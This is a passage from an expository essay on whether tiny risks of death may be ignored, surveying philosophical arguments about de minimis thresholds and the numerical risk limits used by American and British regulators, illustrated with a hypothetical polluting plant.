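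His alternative, developed from the work of David McCarthy, is a right that sufficiently large benefits can override. This avoids forbidding every risky activity while still counting everyone's risk. The benefits must exceed the expected loss of life by some multiple, much like the stricter standard we considered for filters. Suppose a polluting process saves $70 million a year and causes ten expected deaths, which Adler counts at $6 million each. The ratio of benefits to losses is only 7/6, too low to justify the process. If the risks were a hundred times smaller and the savings the same, the ratio would be about 117, and the process might be acceptable. If the savings were also a hundred times smaller, the ratio would again be 7/6, and the process would be wrong however small each person's risk.

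Contractarians, in Adler's broad sense, justify rules by asking what people would agree to, so they should accept at least *ex ante* Pareto, the principle behind Frick's case for Vaccine 2. Adler conjectures that any procedure with a threshold will sometimes violate this principle. Option B in our first comparison of the rules is an example, since the threshold rule leaves the risk in place even though removing it would give every resident a better prospect. People who cared only about the worst possible outcome, as Rawls thought parties to an agreement would, could not use a threshold either, because they would consider every possible outcome, however unlikely.

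Adler leaves open what follows if the parties are not purely self-interested, as in Scanlon's theory. A resident could reasonably reject a principle that lets the operators ignore her risk when removing it would cost almost nothing. The best reply for the operators is that nobody could live under a principle that required people to consider every tiny risk, but this reply depends on the limits of human attention, which ideal decision makers don't have.

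Smith disagrees with Adler and thinks the shopper should ignore nuclear war even if considering it took no effort. But his argument depends on adding up the deaths in a war until they outweigh the groceries. If we instead compare one person's complaint with another's, the deaths never outweigh the groceries, and Adler's conclusion seems right.

### Thresholds for busy officials

Officials have limited attention. Adler points out that infinitely many curves could relate the dose of a chemical to the chance of harm, and no analyst can consider them all. Analysts have to ignore some possibilities, and ignoring the least likely is an obvious way to save work. A threshold can also be a first screen, so that officials analyze a hazard in full only if someone's risk exceeds *t*.

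Saving work isn't enough to justify the screen, since an official who tossed a coin would save even more work. According to Adler, nobody has a good method for telling justified shortcuts from unjustified ones. To find out whether a shortcut is worth taking in a given case, an official would have to compare its result with that of the full analysis, which means doing the work she hoped to avoid. Methods for deciding whether to gather more information don't help, because they require several such analyses.

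The defense succeeds only if its supporters can show that a particular threshold saves more than its mistakes cost. Suppose that screening out a hazard saves an agency $400,000 in analysis, and that some of the discarded hazards are like our plant, with ten expected deaths a year that the agency could have prevented at almost no cost. If one in every 1,000 is like the plant, the loss at Adler's $6 million per death averages $60,000 per discarded hazard in the first year. If one in 100 is, the average loss is $600,000, which is more than the screen saves. An agency could estimate the proportion by fully analyzing a random sample of the hazards it had discarded, which would avoid some of Adler's regress.

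The threshold also has to save effort in practice. An official has to estimate a resident's risk before she can compare it with *t*, and the estimate may take more work than any other part of the analysis. Multiplying it by the number of residents then takes almost no time, and would be enough to distinguish our plant from one that puts the same risk on a hundred people. A threshold on individual risk therefore has to do better than other shortcuts that take only slightly more work.

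The other practical defense is that officials may not try very hard to do what morality requires. They may favor the firms they regulate or pursue their own idea of the public interest, and a fixed threshold might leave them less room to do so than a general instruction to weigh costs and benefits. Adler is skeptical because outsiders can easily check whether a car is going 55 miles an hour but not whether an agency has estimated a one-in-a-million risk correctly. An official who wants to approve the plant could lower the estimate until it fell below the threshold. This defense would need evidence that courts or other reviewers can catch such adjustments more easily than they can catch a slanted cost-benefit analysis, and Adler finds no good evidence that risk estimates are harder to manipulate.

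## Whether ignored chances add up

Even with honest estimates of risk, a threshold can allow deaths, because officials who compare each risk with it separately can ignore them all. If *t* is 10 micromorts a year, the one micromort each resident faces from our plant is far below it, so nobody has a complaint, yet about ten residents die.

### Ten deaths and no complaint

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn this kind of case into a dilemma:

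1. No single threshold suits every population. Among 100 people, a 1 in 10,000 lifetime chance of death would probably kill nobody. In an imaginary world of 10^20 people, a chance of one in a trillion, which the philosopher Martin Peterson took to be negligible beyond doubt, would kill about 100 million.
2. The threshold must therefore depend on how many people face the risk.
3. Officials can then judge the same risk group by group, or for everyone at once.
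4. If they go group by group, they may ignore it in every group, even though somebody is almost certain to die.
5. If they judge it for everyone at once, they have to include its long-run effects and the other risks that later decisions will add. Ordinary officials can't do this, and even perfectly rational ones couldn't unless they could predict the future.
6. If they may choose either method, they can reach contradictory answers about the same risk.

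Suppose officials may ignore a risk of one micromort per person when it affects no more than 10,000 people, since the chance that anyone in such a group dies is only about 1 percent. The city has 1,000 neighborhoods of that size. Each neighborhood, deciding for itself, may ignore the fumes, but the city may not, because the chance that somebody in it dies is 99.995 percent. Steuwer's Water case had the same structure, with counties and a state. Step 5 also weakens the main practical argument for a threshold, that it saves officials work.

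The threshold rule in our option B leaves every resident with a worse prospect than she could have had, so people can object to it without adding up complaints. This objection is open even to a contractualist, who never adds up complaints and might accept step 4 because "somebody will almost certainly die" is not one person's complaint.

Someone might also play down the ten deaths because nobody would notice them. At American rates, about 90,000 people a year would die in a town of ten million, and chance alone would move that total by a few hundred. Some risk managers would ignore any risk whose effects science could never detect. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat an answer by Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise people's chance of death by half a percentage point. If each reaches 1,000 people, each kills five. The first raises the chance from almost zero, so we can identify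 the five people it kills. The second raises it from 1 percent, so deaths rise from 10 to 15, but we can't tell which five it caused. The third raises it from 10 percent, and its five deaths can't be distinguished from the normal variation in about 100 deaths. It would be odd to ignore only the five deaths caused by the third substance.

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend ignoring small risks as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They point out that the debate has relied largely on probabilities, and also consider approaches that focus on uncertainty. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, reply by clarifying their dilemma that officials must apply the principle either locally or globally and run into problems both ways.

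Requiring good knowledge before anyone ignores a risk would be a sensible precaution against bad estimates, but it would not save the ten residents. If toxicologists had tested millions of people and knew that exactly one in a million had the intolerance, officials would only be surer that about ten people were going to die. Lundgren and Stefánsson had argued more generally in 2020 that the dilemma returns no matter what level of certainty someone sets as the threshold.

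### Running the same risk again

If people run an independent one-in-a-million risk *n* times, the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*.

| Times people run the risk | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 percent |
| 100,000 | 9.5 percent |
| 693,000 | 50 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 63 percent |
| 3,000,000 | 95 percent |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995 percent |

A death therefore becomes more likely than not after about 693,000 repetitions. The plant reaches ten million in a single year.

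In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) makes the classic argument against ignoring such chances, and he lists ignoring them among five mistakes in "moral mathematics". In his first example, your vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans by an average of $50 each. The expected benefit of your vote is 200 million × $50 ÷ 100 million, or $100, which may well be worth a trip to the polling station. Parfit allows that it may be irrational to consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but he thinks a nuclear engineer should certainly consider the same chance of killing a million people.

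His engineer example also shows how small risks add up when they are repeated. Suppose each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored chances that small would ignore the risk from every component. But 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each would create 100,000 of these risks a day, and a catastrophe would be more likely than not within a week.

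Parfit concludes that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects very many people or when people will take it very many times, because the large number roughly cancels the small one. He makes a similar argument about tiny benefits, such as an extra drop of water for each of a thousand thirsty men. He admits that the argument is weaker for benefits, since one too small to notice may not be a benefit at all, a problem that doesn't arise for very small chances.

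A contractualist can dispute part of this argument. Your vote is worth $100 only if you add up what 200 million people stand to gain, and no single voter's share could justify the trip to the polls. Likewise, each person within reach of the reactor has the same complaint about a one-in-a-million chance of death whether the accident would kill one person or a million.

The argument from repetition is harder to resist, because the same person may run the risk each time. Someone living beside one of these reactors would face about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every day, though the engineer would have ignored every component that contributed to it. Similarly, if 100 separate plants each expose our residents to one micromort a year, each resident faces about 100 micromorts a year, which is nearly as much as the average American faces from road traffic and ten times our threshold. The risks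 all fall on one person, so the ban on adding different people's complaints does not apply. Proportional discounting can handle this case, because a hundred complaints of one millionth add up to a hundred millionths. The threshold rule counts each risk as zero, so it also counts the total as zero.

### Cutting one danger into pieces

A single risk can also fall below a threshold if its outcomes are described in enough detail. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two military commanders who want to test identical missiles and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003, and each missile has a 0.004 chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people in it, so he must not fire. If Doris's malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101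 in the other. Each of those outcomes has a probability of 0.002, so she ignores them both and may fire. A risk of any size could be ignored in this way if its outcomes were divided finely enough.

One might lower the threshold whenever someone divides the outcomes more finely. Barrington objects with the case of a third commander, Morris, whose missile is slightly safer. Suppose it has a 0.0029 chance of malfunctioning, which is below the threshold, so he may fire. Someone then offers him one of 400 different prizes if the test succeeds. Each successful outcome now has a probability of about 0.0025, so every outcome is below the threshold and he has nothing left to consider. If we lower the threshold enough to include the prizes, he must also consider the malfunction and may no longer fire, even though the offer only improved the deal.

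In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) formulate, but don't endorse, a version that avoids this problem. Their *tail discounting* ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. Doris can ignore the 101 deaths, because the chance of an outcome that bad is 0.002. But the chance of 99 deaths or more is 0.004, so she has to take a malfunction into account, as Boris does.

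Doris's trick doesn't work against our threshold rule, because the rule uses a resident's whole chance of dying from the plant, however many ways she might die. But the operators could get around the rule by dividing the plant. A close neighbor who faces 50 micromorts a year is well above the threshold. If the fumes come equally from ten chimneys, and the operators apply for a separate permit for each, she faces five micromorts a year from each chimney and has no complaint about any of them. Officials could treat everything one company owns as a single source, but then the company could sell the chimneys to ten other companies.

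### Just above the line and just below it

A complaint's weight jumps at the threshold. Suppose a resident faces a risk exactly at the threshold of 10 micromorts a year, so her complaint weighs 10 millionths. A device that cuts her risk to 9.9 micromorts reduces that weight to zero. Planners would value this reduction of 0.1 micromorts as much as a reduction of 10, and they would see no value in a second device that removed the remaining 9.9.

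The jump is even more alarming when planners add up deaths and drop improbable outcomes. They would prefer a 9.9-in-a-million chance of killing all ten million residents (99 expected deaths) to a 10.1-in-a-million chance of killing one person (about one hundred-thousandth of an expected death). Beckstead and Thomas find such results untenable. They also doubt that a threshold does what its supporters want. A chance of 0.000011 can still outweigh any certain benefit if the prize is large enough, and that gamble is hardly more sensible than one with a chance of 0.00001.

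Peterson thought the limit was vague, with no sharp line between risks that are clearly negligible and risks that clearly are not. This explains why people can't agree on a number, but planners still have to decide how much weight to give each complaint. They could avoid a jump by raising the weight steadily from zero at 5 micromorts to its full size at 10, but then every micromort in that range would count double and every micromort below it would still count for nothing.

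That last feature causes trouble even when no risk is near the threshold. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing her patient. She has mixed a chemical into one dose to watch it turn pink, which has raised its risk to 1 in a million. Both risks are below the threshold, so she has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. Lundgren and Stefánsson give a more realistic case, in which an analyst must rank playground paints purely by their health risks. The analyst has to rank two paints as equal, although one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition.

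The clinician could move the threshold to 1 in 50 million, which would rule out the pink dose and allow the ordinary one. But suppose a safer blue vaccine becomes available, with a risk of 1 in a billion. To prefer it to the ordinary dose, she must move the threshold again, to below 1 in 100 million. The ordinary dose then counts as worse than not vaccinating at all, even though nothing about it has changed.

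### Timid, reckless or going in circles

Beckstead and Thomas show that these problems have a deeper source than the crudeness of a fixed line. In their example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Every swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by only 0.1 percent, so each looks well worth it. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers 10^50,000 years of life but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

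There are only three ways to respond. A *timid* theory allows you to refuse one of the swaps, however much bigger the next prize is. A *reckless* theory requires you to give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. A *non-transitive* theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before even though the last is not better than the first. The same choice arises for harms, with years of suffering or numbers of deaths in place of years of happy life.

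Theories that ignore chances below a threshold are timid, and Beckstead and Thomas use an example to show a problem with timid theories. They start with a plan that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second plan, which is surely better, has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of saving 999. Repeat the change, each time saving ten times as many people in the likelier case and one fewer in the other. After 1,000 steps, the plan has a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, this plan must be better than the original, but some timid theories imply that it isn't. Timid theories also make the value of a choice depend on things it can't affect. If the world's value has an upper limit, for instance, relieving poverty now might matter less because people in a remote galaxy once lived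 well.

Reckless theories avoid these results but have other problems. The St. Petersburg game's expected value is infinite, so it beats every prize it could pay out, and you would give back whatever you won for another turn. On weak assumptions, reckless theories also lead to preferring any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside non-transitive theories. Someone who accepts every swap but prefers her first ticket to her last could pay to go through the same cycle of swaps again and again.

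*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to make timidity look reasonable by discounting twice. It starts by assuming that each swap changes the probability by less than the threshold, which explains why each swap looks attractive. But the small losses must count at some stage, so we again have to decide whether to judge them one at a time or together.

Contractualists who compare complaints one against one are timid about numbers of lives even without a threshold, because no complaint can exceed the loss of one life. Suppose rescuers can either save Jones for certain or attempt a rescue with a 99.9 percent chance of saving a million other people. Jones has a complaint of 1 against the attempt, and each of the million has a complaint of 0.999 against saving Jones, so proportional discounting with pairwise comparison favors Jones. Contractualists therefore already avoid recklessness about numbers,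 though with serious drawbacks such as this verdict, and the paradox does not show that they should add a threshold to proportional discounting.

### When each person's answer differs from the town's

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, studies the consequences of ignoring tiny probabilities. One is that what is best for each person may not be best for everyone together. For example, the plant's cheap power might be worth only 0.1 to each resident, on the scale where a death counts as 1,000,000. If a resident ignores her one-micromort risk, the plant improves her prospect by 0.1, and the same is true for all ten million residents. But for the town as a whole, the power is worth only as much as preventing one death, and the plant causes about ten.

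Adler thought such conflicts with *ex ante* Pareto counted against thresholds. In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Kosonen argues instead that anyone who ignores small probabilities should give up the principle. She is responding to an argument in population ethics that uses *ex ante* Pareto to reach an unwelcome conclusion about huge numbers of people with lives barely worth living. Her solution is a problem for contractualists, though, because Frick's case for discounting complaints rested on the idea that a policy which is best for each person is best for all of them.

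Kosonen also finds that people who ignore small probabilities are open to *money pumps*, series of choices that leave a person worse off for certain. The most difficult one works because mixing a risk with something harmless can push it below the threshold. For example, suppose a coin toss will decide whether a resident faces a risk of 15 micromorts. She has a contract that will remove the risk at a price of 1 if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, her chance of death is 7.5 micromorts, which she ignores, so she sees no benefit in the contract and pays 0.1 to cancel it. If the coin lands heads, her risk is 15 micromorts, which she doesn't ignore, so she pays 5 to have it removed. Compared with keeping the contract, she loses 4.1 if the coin lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails.

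She could protect herself by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. But she would plan to cancel the contract and then accept a risk of 15 micromorts, which she must take seriously under her own rule.

### Applying the rule to more at once

Most of these cases arise because someone applies a threshold to too small a part of the problem. An obvious fix is to apply it to whole policies. Pruss (2022) imagines someone who lives forever and keeps being offered the same small chance of a gigantic benefit. If she ignores the chance each time, she will almost certainly miss out on an infinite amount of good. He suggests that she should compare always refusing with always accepting, and ignore only the outcomes that remain improbable for the whole policy. Parfit's engineer could likewise judge a policy of ignoring small component risks by its effect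 on all the reactors together.

This handles repetition well if everyone agrees what the policy is. Suppose officials judge all the plants in a town as one policy, and each plant exposes every resident to one micromort a year. Ten plants leave a resident's risk slightly below 10 micromorts, so she has no complaint. But an eleventh takes her risk over the threshold, and all eleven micromorts count. The last plant gets the blame for risks that the other ten created, although it is no more dangerous than they are. Whether its fumes matter depends on plants its owner doesn't control, much as a timid theory makes the case for relieving poverty depend on what happens in a remote galaxy.

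The policy could instead be everything one person does in her life. At one death per 91 million miles, somebody who drives 500,000 miles in her life has about a 1 in 180 chance of causing a death, which is too large to ignore. Each of her two-mile trips then has to count for its small share of the total, which is exactly how proportional discounting weighs it. If only future driving counts, an old man with 500 miles left to drive faces a total chance of about 1 in 180,000 and may ignore it, while his granddaughter, who has most of her driving ahead of her, must count an identical trip. If past driving counts too, the two are treated alike, but only because his total includes miles that can no longer hurt anyone.

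Finally, we could apply the threshold to what everybody does together. Kosonen calls a proposal of this sort collective difference-making and examines it in connection with the far future. According to a forum *Summary* of her work, she argues that ignoring small probabilities need not undermine longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously. Many people together may have a non-negligible chance of preventing a global disaster even if each person's own chance is negligible.

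But we need a rule for who "together" includes. Parfit faced a similar question about groups who jointly harm someone. If two culprits and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have been fine, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the people who harmed the victim. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group that would have prevented the harm by acting differently. This excludes Astaire, but it doesn't help with our eleven plants. If a resident dies from the fumes of one plant, the smallest such group is that plant's operators, and their share of the risk is below the threshold. Including everyone whose acts add to her risk, now or later, requires the calculation that Lundgren and Stefánsson say nobody can perform.

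A more modest repair is for officials to keep a running total of the risk each resident bears. They could let small risks through until anyone's total reaches the threshold. But the threshold would then save them almost no work, since they would have to estimate every risk they let through and find out who bears it.

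## The thresholds regulators use

Regulators have relied on thresholds for decades despite these problems. The most common one in American rules is 1 in 1,000,000, but that number alone doesn't tell a company whether it may sell a product. An agency applies a numerical limit in four steps:

1. Choose the person whose risk will count, such as the most exposed resident or an average one.
2. Estimate that person's risk from the hazard over a stated period.
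3. Compare the estimate with the limit.
4. Permit the hazard, regulate it or forbid it.

Agencies differ most in the last step. Adler distinguishes two kinds of procedure. In one, officials permit risks below the threshold and ban the rest. In the other, they study the risks above it, for instance by comparing costs with benefits.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the first pattern for drugs that farmers give to food animals. The law forbids a drug that causes cancer unless an approved test finds "no residue" of it in the meat, milk or eggs. No test can detect every trace, so the FDA starts from a level of risk, following the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987). It uses animal experiments to calculate the concentration in the whole diet that would give a test animal a 1 in 1,000,000 lifetime chance of cancer.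 It then adjusts that concentration for meat, which is only part of what people eat. The manufacturer must supply a test sensitive enough to detect the adjusted concentration. If the test finds nothing, the meat legally contains no residue. This rule was in force in August 2026, and it is very close to our threshold rule because it treats a small enough chance of cancer as zero.

Before the FDA chose a level of risk, its limits for carcinogens depended on the smallest amount chemists could detect. Rodricks (2019), a former FDA scientist, recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that this could allow more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one because the test for the potent one was less sensitive.

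### From 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000,000

The FDA's number goes back to Mantel and Bryan (1961), two scientists at the National Cancer Institute. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, they pointed out that no experiment can prove a chemical absolutely safe. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumor, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5 percent, because at any higher risk the chance of seeing no tumors would be below 1 percent. Showing directly, with the same confidence, that a risk was below 1 in 100 million would take about 460 million tumor-free mice. They proposed that officials pick some tiny risk to count as "virtual safety" and calculate the matching dose from experiments at higher doses. They used 1 in 100 million and called the definition arbitrary. Mantel explained the figure by saying "We just pulled it out of a hat," according to Kelly (1991) in *The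 Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*.

The FDA proposed the same figure for animal drugs in 1973 but changed it to 1 in 1,000,000 in its 1977 rule. Its reasons appear in the official notices on DES, a growth drug for cattle, excerpted in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* (2026). The agency had concluded that 1 in 100 million was "unduly limiting" and did little more for public health. In 1979, it explained that the level should not significantly increase people's risk of cancer but should otherwise be as high as possible, so that farmers could use the drugs Congress meant to allow. Outsiders had suggested levels from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA had difficulty choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and took the more cautious figure. Rodricks credits the proposal to the agency's general counsel, Peter Barton Hutt, and calls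 it a policy choice, not a scientific one.

The change looks like a hundredfold relaxation, but the permitted dose also depends on how officials extrapolate from high doses to low ones. Mantel and Bryan measured risk in standard deviations on a bell curve and assumed that it falls by one standard deviation for every tenfold cut in dose. A risk of 4.5 percent lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below. The difference is 3.917, so the safe dose is the tested dose divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300. The FDA later switched to a straight line, on which a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk, because Mantel and Bryan's curve could understate the risk at low doses. For 100 tumor-free mice, the two methods give these results:

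| Lifetime risk counted as safe | Safe dose on Mantel and Bryan's curve | Safe dose on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1/8,300 of the tested dose | 1/4,500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/1,100 | 1/45,000 |

On the original curve, raising the threshold a hundredfold would have raised the permitted dose only about sevenfold. With both the higher threshold and the straight line, the permitted dose in this example is about a fifth of what the 1973 proposal would have allowed. We can therefore learn little from a threshold about how well an agency protects people unless we also know how the agency estimates the risk.

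Kelly's main complaint is that other agencies later began to treat the number as the most risk anyone could accept. The FDA had meant it as a level that was "essentially zero", below which officials need not consider a risk further, and had said that it wasn't defining an acceptable level. Kelly compares the change to a speed limit of one mile an hour, chosen because a car moving more slowly is practically standing still. None of the officials she contacted at agencies using the number knew where it came from. She also says that there was virtually no public debate about it, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's 1979 statement that many comments had attacked the stricter level.

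### American limits

The table adds the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The figures are those Adler gave in 2007, except in the row on animal drugs. The EPA, FDA and OSHA figures refer to cancer. The NRC's figure, a goal set in 1986, refers to prompt deaths from reactor accidents.

| Agency and hazard | Whose risk | Period | Level | What follows |
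|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, air pollutants that cause cancer | The most exposed individual | Lifetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | Above it, EPA considers stricter emission standards |
| EPA, inactive waste sites | Someone with "reasonable maximum exposure" | Lifetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | Below it, EPA requires no cleanup |
| FDA, additives exempt from an outright ban | A consumer at the 90th percentile | Lifetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | FDA licenses additives up to this level |
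| FDA, drugs for food animals | A consumer, based on the risk to test animals | Lifetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | Below it, the food counts as having no residue |
| OSHA, workplace carcinogens | A worker exposed for a whole working life | Lifetime | 1 in 1,000 | Well below it, OSHA does not regulate |
| NRC, reactor accidents | An average individual near the plant | Year | 1 in 2,000,000 | A goal for licensing and regulating reactors |

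The NRC's figure covers only one year, which makes it look like the strictest in the table. Over 70 years it comes to about 1 in 29,000, or 35 times the EPA's level. The NRC set this goal at a thousandth of the risk of prompt death that Americans face from all other accidents.

The levels vary even within one agency. Kelly notes that target risks in different EPA regulations for arsenic differed by a factor of a million. For abandoned waste sites, the EPA's 1990 plan treats any risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 as generally acceptable, and uses the lower risk as a "point of departure" for discussing each site. Kelly also cites Curtis Travis and colleagues, who reviewed 132 federal decisions and found that agencies in practice accepted risks of around 1 in 10,000.

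For chemicals that don't cause cancer, officials often don't use a probability. The FDA finds the highest dose that produced no observed harm in animals and usually divides it by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and from one person to another. It licenses an additive if a consumer at the 90th percentile of intake would take in no more than the resulting dose. Toxicologists consider such a dose reasonably certain to be harmless, but nobody has to state what chance of harm remains. Adler counts this standard as a threshold too, expressed in words.

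### Whether the law allows a trivial risk

Whether officials may ignore a small risk depends on the statute they enforce, and two American cases came out in opposite ways.

In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an OSHA rule that would have cut the benzene workers could breathe from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was to reduce carcinogens as far as technology and an industry's finances allowed, without first showing that existing levels posed a significant danger. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA must find a "significant" risk before it regulates. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wasn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant.

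Stevens left it to OSHA to draw a line somewhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. But they cover different periods. Someone who drank eight glasses of the water a day for 70 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 5,000, so the real gap is much smaller.

The other justices who rejected the limit had further reasons. Lewis Powell thought that OSHA must also show a reasonable relationship between a rule's costs and its benefits. The Court declined to require this the following year in a case about cotton dust, so OSHA must reduce any significant risk it finds from a toxic substance as far as is feasible. William Rehnquist thought that Congress, not an agency, had to decide whether "the statistical possibility of future deaths should ever be disregarded" because of cost. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* describes the decision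 to reject the limit as a major push toward estimating risks in numbers, since an agency that must prove a risk is significant needs a way to measure it.

The second case concerned the Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision under which no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. According to ELR's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the EPA had approved four pesticides as additives before anyone had evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988, it found that they did but refused to withdraw its approval, because it considered the risk negligible. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the EPA defined a negligible risk as at most a one-in-a-million chance of cancer from 70 years of exposure. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the clause made no exception for negligible risks, and the Supreme Court let the ruling stand.

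The clause works like the full-weight rule, because the additive's chance of causing cancer makes no difference. It also has the same weakness when banning one risk creates another. The EPA's administrator, William Reilly, complained that farmers might have to replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones. The ban didn't cover raw food, so farmers might be allowed to use a pesticide on a raw tomato but not on one meant for processing, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. Congress ended this inconsistency for pesticides in 1996. Turner (2011) concludes that the new law replaced the ban with a limit of one in a million on the risk of cancer from residues in both raw and processed food.

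### Britain's three bands

Some officials use two thresholds so that a risk doesn't pass straight from negligible to unacceptable. Kelly quotes a New Jersey policy for waste incinerators under which a new risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is negligible, one above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and officials judge anything in between case by case.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies a similar scheme across industry. It developed the scheme for nuclear power stations and extended it in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001. The figures usually quoted from that document are risks of death per year:

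| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops or becomes safer, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator reduces the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing further, unless a reasonable precaution is available |

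These are guidelines, and HSE acknowledged in its earlier document on nuclear risk that exactly the same limits need not apply to every hazard. The 2001 scheme remains in use. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* refers inspectors of major-hazard sites to it for HSE's approach, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) links its own decisions to it.

Britain's lower threshold is a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, while the FDA's limit is 1 in 1,000,000 over a lifetime, so the British figure is about 70 times as high. Most work carries a risk above the British threshold. The average British worker's risk of 3.7 micromorts a year falls in the tolerable band, as does the average farm worker's 81.

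Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk within that band is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, a British court interpreted the phrase to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This resembles the stricter standard we tried on the plant's filters, but British law has no fixed multiplier, so operators and inspectors can argue about what counts as grossly disproportionate.

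The scheme weighs complaints in two ways. The upper line protects each person separately, since benefits to others cannot normally justify putting one resident above it. Below that line, operators add up the deaths a precaution would prevent and compare the total with its cost, much as a utilitarian would, but they give extra weight to safety.

### Accidents that kill many at once

Limits on individual risk treat a hazard that kills 100 people separately the same as one that kills them all in one explosion. Regulators of dangerous sites therefore also limit *societal risk*, the chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people. They often plot it as an F–N curve, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. As Nicholls explains, the acceptable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises, and the important choice is how steep to make that fall.

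Under the British criterion usually quoted from the 2001 document, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This sets only one point on the curve, but analysts often extend it into a line on which the permitted frequency halves whenever the number of deaths doubles. The permitted number of expected deaths is then the same for accidents of every size.

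Dutch planners long used a much steeper guideline for hazardous sites, starting at ten deaths:

F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N² a year.

Suppose a site can have only one kind of accident, which always kills the same number of people.

| Deaths in the accident | Highest frequency on the extended British line | Expected deaths a year | Highest frequency under the Dutch formula | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
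| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The extended British line gives each death the same weight, whether people die together or separately. Under the Dutch formula, an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills ten, although it kills only ten times as many. One accident with 100 deaths therefore counts as much as 100 accidents with ten deaths each. If we extended the formula down to single deaths, 100 people dying together would count as much as 10,000 dying separately.

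The complaints of those at risk do not easily justify that extra weight. A resident's chance of death is the same whether or not her neighbors would die in the same explosion, and she loses no more if they do. Other people may lose more, because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals or leave nobody to rebuild a town. Planners could count those losses directly, but nothing suggests that they grow exactly with the square of the number of deaths. The public may also dread large accidents more, but that is a separate question.

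The Dutch planners' formula, which gives extra weight to large accidents, also conflicts with some ex post views. Concentrating deaths in a rare accident improves the chance that nobody dies, so Tadros would consider a single large accident the better risk, and Otsuka's method would give its victims a weaker complaint.

### The plant under these limits

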